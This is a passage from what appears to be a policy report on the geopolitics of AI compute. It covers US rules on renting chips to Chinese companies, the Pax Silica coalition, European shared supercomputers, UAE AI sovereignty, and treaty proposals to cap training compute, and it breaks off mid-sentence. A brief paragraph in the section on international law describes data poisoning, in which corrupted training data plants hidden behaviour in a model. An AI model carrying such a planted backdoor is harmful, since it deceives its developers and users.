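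This exception could be very large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites on ChinaTalk's list, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance needs a lot of compute to recommend videos, but it also develops language models. The same chips can do both, so an inspector visiting the data centre would see identical servers either way.

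#### Ninety days for existing operators

Data centres that provided "significant" compute to Chinese companies before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS does not define "significant" here, but the threshold seems to be the same 12 million TPP. According to ChinaTalk, BIS reviews applications case by case, expects about a hundred more applications a year, and has not said what factors it will consider.

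Past applications give Chinese tenants little reason to expect approval. The House of Representatives disclosed on 19 November that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without a decision. If ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute is right, the chips would have roughly doubled the total compute that Chinese companies rent and own abroad.

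### How a chip can need a licence without moving

Suppose the Johor operator buys its 2,000 H200s for Malaysian customers, and everyone involved follows the rules. A year later the customers leave, and the operator wants to rent 1,000 of the chips to Alibaba. The operator now needs a US licence, even though nobody is shipping anything.

US export law counts a change in an item's end use or end user within the same country as an in-country transfer, even if the item stays where it is. BIS treats the switch to Alibaba as such a transfer. WilmerHale points out that the rule applies to anyone who possesses the chips, including an operator who had no part in importing them. For shipments after 19 November, sellers must warn their customers that a later change of end use or end user requires authorization.

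American cloud companies have no exemption from this part of the rule. Microsoft, for example, needs authorization to rent more than 760 H200s in Johor to ByteDance. The new section does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in a Virginia data centre, because chips that stay in the United States are not exported. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

Critics object that the United States is regulating what a Malaysian company does in Malaysia, with its own chips, for a customer that Malaysian law allows it to serve. China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The objection rests on state sovereignty, which normally leaves such conduct to the state where it happens.

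The US answers that the rule only stops companies from getting around existing restrictions. BIS calls it "a logical extension of existing controls", in a TechCrunch passage reproduced by The Vanguard USA (2026). If a Chinese company may not buy 1,000 H200s because of what it could do with them, it makes little sense to let it rent 1,000 and do the same things. The buyer also accepts American technology on American conditions, and can avoid those conditions by buying other chips.

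This is a good answer for chips sold since 19 November, because the buyer knew the conditions. It is weaker for chips bought earlier, when BIS's published advice was that renting out compute fell outside the regulations. The rule's wording reflects some of this difficulty. Operators who miss the 90-day deadline "face future export restrictions", and WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition their licence would lift. In practice, they risk being refused any more American chips, which is serious for a company that has to replace its hardware every few years. The exception for Virginia also weakens the argument a little, since a model trained there is just as useful to the Chinese company. But US officials can inspect a data centre in Virginia, whereas they need Malaysia's consent to inspect one in Johor.

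American lawyers have also questioned whether Congress gave BIS this power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports of goods, software and technology. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the law to cloud access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. A company that challenges the rule could cite both the bill and the old advice.

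### How governments and companies have responded

China's government reacted within a day. The foreign ministry criticized the rule, and the commerce ministry said it violated what the two countries' leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry specified the countermeasures.

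Singapore's government did not publicly dispute the US claim to jurisdiction. Two ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and exploring how to secure "trusted access" for Singaporean ones. They added that Singapore does not condone companies using it to evade other countries' export controls. Garekar expects a two-tier market that favours American cloud companies. Singapore's home affairs ministry also says US law enforcement did little to help its investigations of server sales, despite repeated requests.

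Malaysia has more to lose because most of the visible Chinese-rented capacity is in Johor. Its data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These figures can help officials find missing chips, but they do not show who is renting the rest.

Some companies had already begun to withdraw. In early November, according to ChinaTalk, Oracle gave up a deal to rent 100,000 chips to Tencent, reportedly for five years, because US officials were worried about it. Law firms are advising operators to check who their customers are and to send BIS their objections to the rule. Morrison Foerster suggests commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. Because BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, companies must already follow it, but they can ask for changes until 19 January 2027.

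John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the rule. The main official step since then has been against individual companies. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026).

### What is hard to enforce

A data centre operator can look up a customer in a company register, but the register may show only a local firm with local directors. Finding the ultimate parent can require records from several countries, some of which don't publish them. The check is even harder if BIS also expects operators to consider control, because a Chinese company can control a customer through loans or contracts without owning any of its shares.

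Cloud companies often rent capacity from each other and resell it, so the operator may know only the first customer and not the one who runs the model. The rule covers intermediaries, but BIS still has to show that the supplier knew, or should have known, about a customer two or three contracts away.

Splitting work between unlinked sites is easier for inference than for training. Copies of a finished model can answer users independently, so a company could rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators and stay below the threshold everywhere. Chips used for training, however, must exchange results constantly. Because the threshold is low, a company that wanted 100,000 H100s without any site passing it would need more than 130 separate data centres, and if it connected them well enough to train one model, they would probably count as linked.

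Enforcement also depends on BIS, which did not write the rule. Its announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says he had never seen this happen with a BIS rule. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it strictly, and reports that President Trump got Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang about a week after BIS issued the rule.

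ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops would set back China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would require BIS to stop roughly half of the rented compute. The model counts only compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. The delay in Chinese models' capabilities would probably be shorter, because their developers can learn from American models.

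Rhodium Group compares two broader policies. In the first, the US government lets Chinese companies rent compute through American cloud providers, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if China succeeds in making many more chips. In the second, the government cracks down on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, and the ratio in 2030 is 17 if Chinese chip production stays weak or 5 if it grows strongly. The stricter policy therefore more than triples the ratio if Chinese production stays weak, but raises it by only about two-thirds if production grows strongly. The rental rule accounts for only part of either increase.

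## Blocs, shared compute and national AI sovereignty

Countries that make no AI chips can try to secure computing capacity by joining a bloc led by a supplier, sharing machines with other states, or building a national data centre filled with imported hardware. Many do all three at once. Germany, for example, belongs to the American-led bloc, helps pay for the EU's shared supercomputers and hosts the fastest of them. The US government can still refuse an export licence under any of these arrangements, so their value depends on what the supplier has promised and what a country could still run if deliveries stopped.

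### What members of Pax Silica promise

Pax Silica is a coalition that the US State Department founded to secure AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed its founding declaration on 12 December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), but Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The status of the Philippines is also unclear. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) listed it as a member in June, but a Philippine news report, *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026), described it as still waiting to sign a framework agreement in November.

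*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) is about a page long. In its only sentence on access to AI technology, the members state that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of that technology. They did not agree on quantities, dates, who counts as trusted, or what a member can do if another refuses to supply it. They also recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies on sensitive technologies, which in practice means export controls and the screening of foreign investment. The declaration does not name China, but its objections to overcapacity and dumping are the usual Western complaints about Chinese industry.

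The Pax Silica declaration is not legally binding. According to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, the European Commission asked the US State Department about its legal status before the EU joined, then told member states that it was a political statement. Paulic reports in *EU member states set to authorise Commission* that the EU also keeps its regulatory autonomy. Members therefore have no enforceable obligation under the declaration to withhold chipmaking tools from China, and no legal claim to chips if they cannot get them.

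Members have since signed two more texts, neither of which obliges a member to sell anything. In June 2026, 35 governments signed a statement on AI, agreeing to expand access to compute and to explore exporting AI systems together, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). On 15 November, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. The declaration contains shared definitions of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and its signatories resolved to set up working groups. The State Department proposed five, on subjects such as supply chains and security.

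Membership guarantees little. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration on a Sunday, and the next day BIS released its new chip rule, which required licences for many shipments of H200s to either country from that Thursday. The rule also restricts AI chips designed by start-ups in Israel, another signatory. Germany and Japan need no licences, but this was already true before they joined. Membership might still help an applicant in a case-by-case review, since officials consider how well the country cooperates.

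Governments have other reasons to join Pax Silica. The Philippines hopes for a 4,000-acre industrial centre, which opponents say would displace farming and fishing communities. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers of India's decision to join described Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could control the chokepoints in the chip supply chain. A country would rather be inside such a club than outside it. But the Carnegie Endowment adds that the State Department has always presented the initiative as more about AI than chips.

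European governments disagreed about joining Pax Silica. France blocked the EU's entry in March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission*, and described the pact as colonisation, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted to join. The Commission signed in June, about three weeks after publishing plans to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticises the EU for joining without a debate in the European Parliament or a published impact assessment. The criticism is fair, although a text that creates no obligations would not normally need either.

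### What the American AI Exports Program sells

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. The Commerce Department, which runs it, now calls it the American SI Exports Program. The department selects consortia that can each supply a complete AI system, and US officials then offer these systems to foreign governments and businesses. The program does not provide free compute.

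The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the conditions. Each consortium must cover five "layers": hardware, data, models, security and applications. An American company has to lead it, and nobody from China or another "country of concern" may take part. At least 51% of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States. This could be difficult for servers with Taiwanese chips and South Korean memory, but the Commerce Department can accept a package that misses the target. Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model, but an open-weight model from an allied country qualifies if an American company adapts, secures and supports it.

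In exceptional cases, a foreign company can provide the models or most of the hardware as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its own country. Mistral, the leading French developer, could supply its closed models in a package for France but not for Kenya. A package for Kenya could still include Mistral's open-weight models if an American company adapted, secured and supported them.

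The chosen consortia may get introductions to foreign officials, faster review of their export licence applications, and priority for federal loans, but the call for proposals rules out any guarantee of a licence, a loan or a sale. The Export-Import Bank, which finances US exports, started an initiative called ExportAI in May 2026, according to Pillsbury (2026). Buyers would probably benefit most from the faster licence review, which could shorten the wait for a company in Malaysia but would not help one in Germany.

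Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026, and on 16 November the department chose 33 consortia. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. A second route opened on 30 November for groups that already have a specific foreign deal in mind. These groups need to supply only the layers the buyer wants, and they get the same support, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*.

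Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government could end up approving deals that companies would have made anyway. The selection rules make this quite likely, because first-round applicants did not have to name a buyer and the department promised to accept every proposal it found to be in the national interest. A place on the list is therefore little evidence of new exports. Better evidence would be a customer who had been about to buy from Huawei but chose an American package because of the loan or the quicker licence.

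### Europe's shared supercomputers

European states pool money for computing through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a Luxembourg-based body that the EU runs with more than 30 participating countries. Its fastest machine is JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. JUPITER cost about €500 million, which the EU and Germany split equally. The EU receives computing time in proportion to its payment and distributes it to researchers and companies across the participating countries.

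At 40% utilization, the whole of JUPITER could train the hypothetical model with 400 billion weights in about 44 days. In practice many projects share the machine, and most get a small part of it. The EU has also chosen 19 "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with support staff for AI developers. Start-ups and small companies can apply to them for free computing time, and the middle category of access allows up to 50,000 chip-hours:

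50,000 × 3,600 seconds × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 7 × 10²² FLOP

That is about one five-hundredth of what the hypothetical model needs. A start-up can use it to adapt an existing open-weight model or train a small one. It can apply for more, but has to compete for it.

The Commission wants to close some of this gap with up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. It announced a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025 and received 76 expressions of interest that year. The EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, participating states must pay at least as much, and private investors cover the rest. The budget seems realistic because 100,000 chips at $30,000 each cost $3 billion and a fifth of the fund is €4 billion, although buildings and power cost extra. One such site could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in less than a year. The Commission's June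 2026 plans for European cloud and data-centre capacity, listed in SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026), go further in the same direction.

Pooling helps European developers who could not afford to rent so many chips, and no single government decides who gets time on the machines. It does much less to reduce dependence on the foreign supplier. The EU is funding the development of a European processor for part of JUPITER, but the machine's AI work runs on Nvidia's chips, and the gigafactories will probably need them too. Under its trade agreement with the United States, the EU is set to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 1.3 million chips, more than twice as many as all five gigafactories would hold.

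### What poorer countries can expect

Countries such as Kenya and Bangladesh cannot join EuroHPC and could not easily pay for a gigafactory. Governments discussed the position of such countries at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's declaration. It refers to a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to widen access to basic AI resources such as compute. The charter is voluntary, and no government pledged a specific number of chips under it.

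India's government subsidises private data centres that rent out chips to Indian researchers and start-ups for about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour, well below the usual market price. The scheme had about 38,000 chips at the time of the summit, and the government announced 20,000 more. The chips are for Indian users, however, and nearly all the advanced ones are American designs.

At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI, which would pay for training, data and computing power in developing countries. Even if the fund raised the full amount and spent it only on chips, it would buy about 100,000, as many as one European gigafactory, and leave nothing for electricity. The UN has no chips to distribute and cannot issue export licences, so the fund would depend on the same suppliers as everyone else.

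### AI sovereignty in Abu Dhabi

*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to develop, deploy and control AI systems "free from foreign dependence or manipulation". The definition covers data, compute and model weights. By January 2026, governments in more than 50 countries had started nearly 130 AI sovereignty programmes, according to an index by the think tank CNAS that Kurosaki cites. Some governments set a lower standard. Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, speaks of "Collaborative Sovereignty", which a country builds through alliances (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*).

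The United Arab Emirates is a good test of national AI sovereignty because it has more money and energy for AI than almost any other country without a chip industry. G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the government, is building a one-gigawatt data centre called Stargate UAE. The chips come from Nvidia, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the site. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 to import up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips or their equivalent, roughly the computing power of 80,000 H100s. The UAE also develops its own open-weight models, the Falcon series, but it trained the largest early one, Falcon 180B, on chips rented from Amazon.

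The table lists what would happen if each American supplier withdrew.

| What the UAE imports | What stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's chips | New deliveries and replacements | Installed chips, until they fail |
| Nvidia's software | Updates, security fixes and support | Installed copies |
| OpenAI's models | All access, almost at once | Nothing, unless the UAE can seize and use the weights |
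| Open-weight models | New versions, if the developer stops publishing | Downloaded copies |
| Oracle's and OpenAI's operating staff | Daily maintenance and administration | The building, the power supply and local staff |

The installed chips would last for some time. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of them in a year at that rate, and many such faults are repairable. The greater danger is that the UAE's share of the world's compute would shrink quickly as other countries kept buying chips.

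Access to models is much easier to cut off, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can close a customer's account in minutes. Microsoft, an American company, did something similar in July 2025 when it suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the EU had imposed sanctions on Nayara. The refiner lost access to its own data, email and other software in India, went to court in Delhi, and got the services back within about a week.

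The UAE does not fully control who may use its chips either, since BIS must license the shipments or approve the users in advance. G42's chief executive said in 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners, and in February 2026 it announced a compliance framework designed for Pax Silica. By Kurosaki's definition, the UAE is not sovereign in AI. It has bought a large amount of compute, which it can use for purposes the US government accepts. Unlike a country that rents everything from abroad, it could still run its own Falcon models on the installed chips if all its suppliers left.

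Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, said at the Hudson Institute that America's opponents use dependency "as a leash". He also wants American-led systems to become the "global default". A country that adopted those systems would trade the risk of Chinese pressure for the risk of American pressure. That may be sensible for a close ally, but the ally would still depend on a foreign supplier.

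### Whether international law protects weights from spies

A state with its own data centre also has to keep foreign intelligence agencies out of it. States disagree about whether breaking into another country's computers violates its sovereignty, according to Kurosaki, who teaches international law at Tohoku University in Japan. France and the African Union hold that any unauthorized access by a foreign state is a violation, whatever its effects. Japan and most Western states consider it a violation only if it causes physical damage, a loss of functionality or interference with the work of government. Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule in cyberspace and relies instead on the ban on coercive intervention. The United States has avoided a clear answer.

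These positions largely follow from states' interests. A strict rule protects a state's own networks but makes its agencies' break-ins abroad unlawful, and Britain and the United States have cared more about keeping their agencies free to operate abroad.

Kurosaki argues that AI changes this calculation. Suppose a foreign agency copies a model's weights from a data centre in Virginia. The model still works, the computers are undamaged, and nobody has forced the US government to do anything. The theft is a violation under the French position but probably not under the Japanese or British one. Data poisoning raises a similar problem. An attacker corrupts the training data so that the model learns hidden behaviour, which may not show for months or years. Until it does, the victim can hardly prove any damage. Researchers found that $60 would have been enough to poison parts of the datasets used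 to train major models.

The legal label matters because only a violation of international law entitles a state to take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as breaking into the attacker's network in return. Without a violation, the victim can still impose sanctions, expel diplomats or prosecute the hackers, but its allies have no common legal basis for anything stronger. Kurosaki concludes that the US government wants others to treat its AI systems as protected while avoiding the strict legal rule that would protect them. He thinks customary law is moving toward that rule, but he does not tell the US to adopt it.

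Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, set out the opposing position in 2020. Customary law arises when states behave consistently because they believe the law requires it. Ney said there was not enough such practice to prohibit all cyber operations on another state's territory without its consent. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, made a similar argument in 2018. Defenders of this position add that international law has never banned espionage as such. They also have a practical reason to keep espionage legal, because intelligence agencies may be the only ones able to find a secret training run in a hostile country.

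Kurosaki is more persuasive about interests than about law. An export control on model weights shows that a government considers them valuable, but not that it thinks copying them violates international law. He accepts that domestic laws alone do not prove such a belief. A change in Britain's or the United States' official legal position would be much stronger evidence. One of his main examples has also weakened since he wrote in July 2026. He cites the US control on model weights as an official finding that they matter to national security, but BIS formally removed that control in November, as Holland & Knight report.

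Even the strict rule would not help the UAE if a supplier stopped selling it chips, because the rule prohibits intrusion into networks and ending sales involves none. Under the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), a state may end trade with another when it sees fit unless a treaty or another specific obligation prevents it, and the Pax Silica declaration is not such a treaty.

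### What middle powers could demand

Governments that buy AI products also have some power over the companies that sell them. In PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members use this power together. A company could sell its models in their combined markets only if it had them tested before release and let independent auditors check its work. The participating governments would share testing facilities and incident reports. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on a programme before the June 2027 AI summit in Geneva.

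Experience in the EU suggests that companies would mostly comply with stricter rules set by a group of countries. The AI Act already requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice for such models in 2025. Meta refused to sign but stayed in the European market. Safety tests cost little compared with what a company earns from several hundred million customers. However, Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, so countries that set stricter rules might get the newest models later.

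The plan could miss some dangerous models, because market access is a condition on sales and a developer can train a model and use it internally without selling it. To cover such models, auditors would have to examine how the company trains and secures all its models, and the company might refuse such a broad demand from foreign governments. The US government could also retaliate against countries that adopt the plan. Brazil needs US licences for advanced chips, and India, Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the June statement on AI, signed by 35 governments, as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The commitment is not binding, but American negotiators would bring it up.

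Middle powers also supply equipment and components that American companies cannot do without, such as Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory. A threat to withhold them would put much more pressure on Nvidia than an audit requirement in Brazil. But it would also hurt ASML and Samsung, and the Dutch and South Korean governments depend on the United States for their defence. Middle powers seem able to agree on a common testing standard, but not to enforce it with a supply boycott.

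### Belfield's trade of chips for regulation

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that the supplying states set the condition instead. He modeled the proposal on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and in return can get civil nuclear technology.

Belfield's plan starts with domestic law. A state would require developers to report training runs above a threshold, currently set at 10²⁶ FLOP, and to assess the risks, protect the weights and have the model tested. An International AI Agency would then check whether the state's rules met a common standard and whether the state enforced them. Under the last part, the Secure Chips Agreement, only states that the agency had certified could import advanced chips. To keep the chips from going elsewhere, members would register each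 one under a unique number and later carry out random audits.

Belfield thinks the plan could work because few companies make the necessary goods. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He also assumes that the best models will keep needing more compute. He projects that a training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. At 40% utilization, that run would take about four months on 50 million H100s, which is more than twice all the AI compute in the world at the end of 2025, so his date may be too early. The plan can still work if it is, as long as frontier training takes far more chips than a state could smuggle. Belfield says the plan would make less sense if better algorithms reduced the need for compute or if developers could spread training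 over many distant sites.

Belfield's condition differs from current US practice, in which BIS considers whether chips might reach China but not how the buyer's country regulates AI. Under his plan, Malaysia could qualify for chips by passing and enforcing an AI law, whatever its relations with Beijing. Non-aligned countries would probably find this fairer, and it would give them a reason to regulate.

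The difficulty is that the US government, as a supplier, would have to sell chips to certified states that it distrusts, possibly including China, and let foreign inspectors judge its own rules. When Belfield wrote, an American executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Trump revoked it in January 2025, which removed the main federal requirement that an agency could have certified. The other members could in principle withhold chips from the United States as well, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, but Taiwan relies on American weapons and would be unlikely to take part.

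The nuclear treaty did not stop India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined, from building nuclear weapons. A state that rejected the Secure Chips Agreement would have fewer options today, since Huawei makes so few chips. If Chinese factories learned to make competitive chips in large numbers, that state could buy from them and ignore the agency.

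## Treaty proposals to limit training compute

Belfield's plan would give a state chips in return for regulating AI, but it would not limit the size of the models that a certified state may train. Other researchers have designed treaties that would limit model size and bind all states, including the United States and China.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that would let developers train very large models only under audit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban such training outright. MIRI, a Californian organisation, has long warned that AI much smarter than humans could wipe out humanity. In October 2026, more than two dozen academics published a working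 paper on a "hardwired pause", which would replace the chips that train models with chips that can only run them. Two of the academics explain the plan in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus.

| | Conditional treaty | MIRI agreement | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it prohibits | Training above a threshold without audits | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and research into better training methods | Making chips that can train frontier models |
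| Who decides | A network of AI safety institutes | The United States and China, each with a veto | The United States and China, with the states that supply chipmaking equipment |
| Who may join | States that accept the audits | Every state; those outside get no AI chips | Other states, once the United States and China agree |
| What a violator faces | An order to pause development | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Loss of supplies and a return to the race |

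### Audits above a threshold

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. Scholefield and colleagues therefore use a training compute threshold to select models for audit. Auditors would examine the model, the company's information security and how the company manages risk.

An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the treaty's audits and could pause a model's development if it found the risks unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the EU, but none in China, so the network would need a Chinese member before it could cover DeepSeek or Alibaba. The British and American institutes test models by agreement with the developers, so both governments would have to give them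 the legal power to stop a training run.

Proposed thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and his co-authors 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. A single H100 running at 40% utilization would reach the lowest threshold in about a month and the highest in about 800 years. Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so the choice of threshold mostly reflects the proposer's attitude to risk.

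The audits have a similar problem. Britain's institute has stated that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that passing is only weak evidence of danger. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. He would prefer tests that could persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make one with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to prove that their models are safe.

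With tests this imperfect, most cases could depend on who bears the burden of proof. The institutes would rarely be able to stop a company if they had to prove that its model was dangerous. If developers had to prove safety instead, hardly any could do so for a new frontier model, and the conditional treaty would come close to a ban.

### A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP

In 2023, Miotti and Wasil published a draft treaty that was the forerunner of the MIRI agreement. It would have banned training above 10²¹ FLOP, and its members would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review this limit. In a companion proposal, they suggested that an international consortium, MAGIC, develop models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP on everyone's behalf.

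MIRI's draft agreement keeps the ban but leaves out the consortium. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires permission for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement, because nobody can recall the open-weight ones. The agreement's technical body may allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

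Developers already train models with more compute than the cap allows. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models exceeded the cap in mid-2025. They set the cap low to leave a margin for error. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

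To get permission for a training run, a developer would have to submit its training code and data for review, and could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. These rules would affect quite small projects. A European start-up can get up to about 7 × 10²² FLOP of free computing on the EU's shared machines, so either the United States or China could veto a project of that size in Germany.

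The agreement also requires states, within 120 days, to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in sites that they declare for inspection. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of small clusters may have to move them into a large data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model in secret but would struggle to exceed the cap. The limit is nearly fifty times stricter than the threshold in the US rental rule.

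The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only by consensus and can admit other powerful states. A technical body would do the daily work, but either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council confirmed it. A country that benefited from a loose threshold could therefore block a tighter one.

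Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow if the two largest powers agree. For Taiwan, whose statehood China disputes, they suggest the same arrangement as for its nuclear facilities, which it opens to international inspection without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will to sign such an agreement today, so they propose that states enter it in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and share information and accepting more demanding obligations later. They also consider gathering the chips in steps. States might declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and sites with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. Slower deadlines, however, give a state more time to hide chips.

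The ban would last until researchers had shown over several years that they could solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues think this may take decades.

### Chips that can run a model but not train it

The hardwired pause limits training through chip design. After each prediction in training, a chip works backwards through the model's calculations to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and then overwrites the weights. Inference needs neither step, so a designer can leave what training requires out of the chip, most simply by making the weights impossible to overwrite.

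At least one such chip exists. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article about the Toronto start-up Taalas, describes how the company permanently etches all 8 billion weights of one of Meta's Llama models into a chip called the HC1. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for a user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, but according to the article, nobody had published an independent test. At the same density, the hypothetical model with 400 billion weights would need about fifty such chips. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by a team that includes engineers from the Chinese chip company Cambricon, presents a similar design to reduce the energy that inference uses.

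These chips have not replaced Nvidia's because developers bring out better models every few months, which makes a chip with an old model's weights much less valuable. A pause on new models would remove that disadvantage, according to a Mint article that shares three authors with the working paper. Demand for answers from existing models would then pay for the new hardware.

Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, describes inference-only chips more broadly to Nautilus, as chips that restrict the operations needed for training. This wider category could be harder to police. Training involves working backwards through a model, which mostly uses the same kind of multiplications as running it forwards, so a skilled programmer could probably do some training on a chip that can load any weights. Etching the weights into the chip avoids this, but manufacturers would need a new chip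 design for each approved model.

Under the plan, governments would first stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models, and the factories would switch to inference-only chips. The old chips would continue to run models under monitoring until there were enough inference-only chips, and their owners would then retire them. Scientists could still use some training chips for declared research in internationally governed "preserves".

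Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, the Spanish version of the Mint article, think such a pause could last a decade or more. Their main reason is that a state which changed its mind could not quickly get new training chips. It would have to rebuild a supply chain that depends on a few companies in several countries, and other governments would probably notice. It could not easily fall back on old chips either, since most would be gone and frontier training takes so many. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If these were Nvidia's B200s running at 40% utilization, five months of training comes to about

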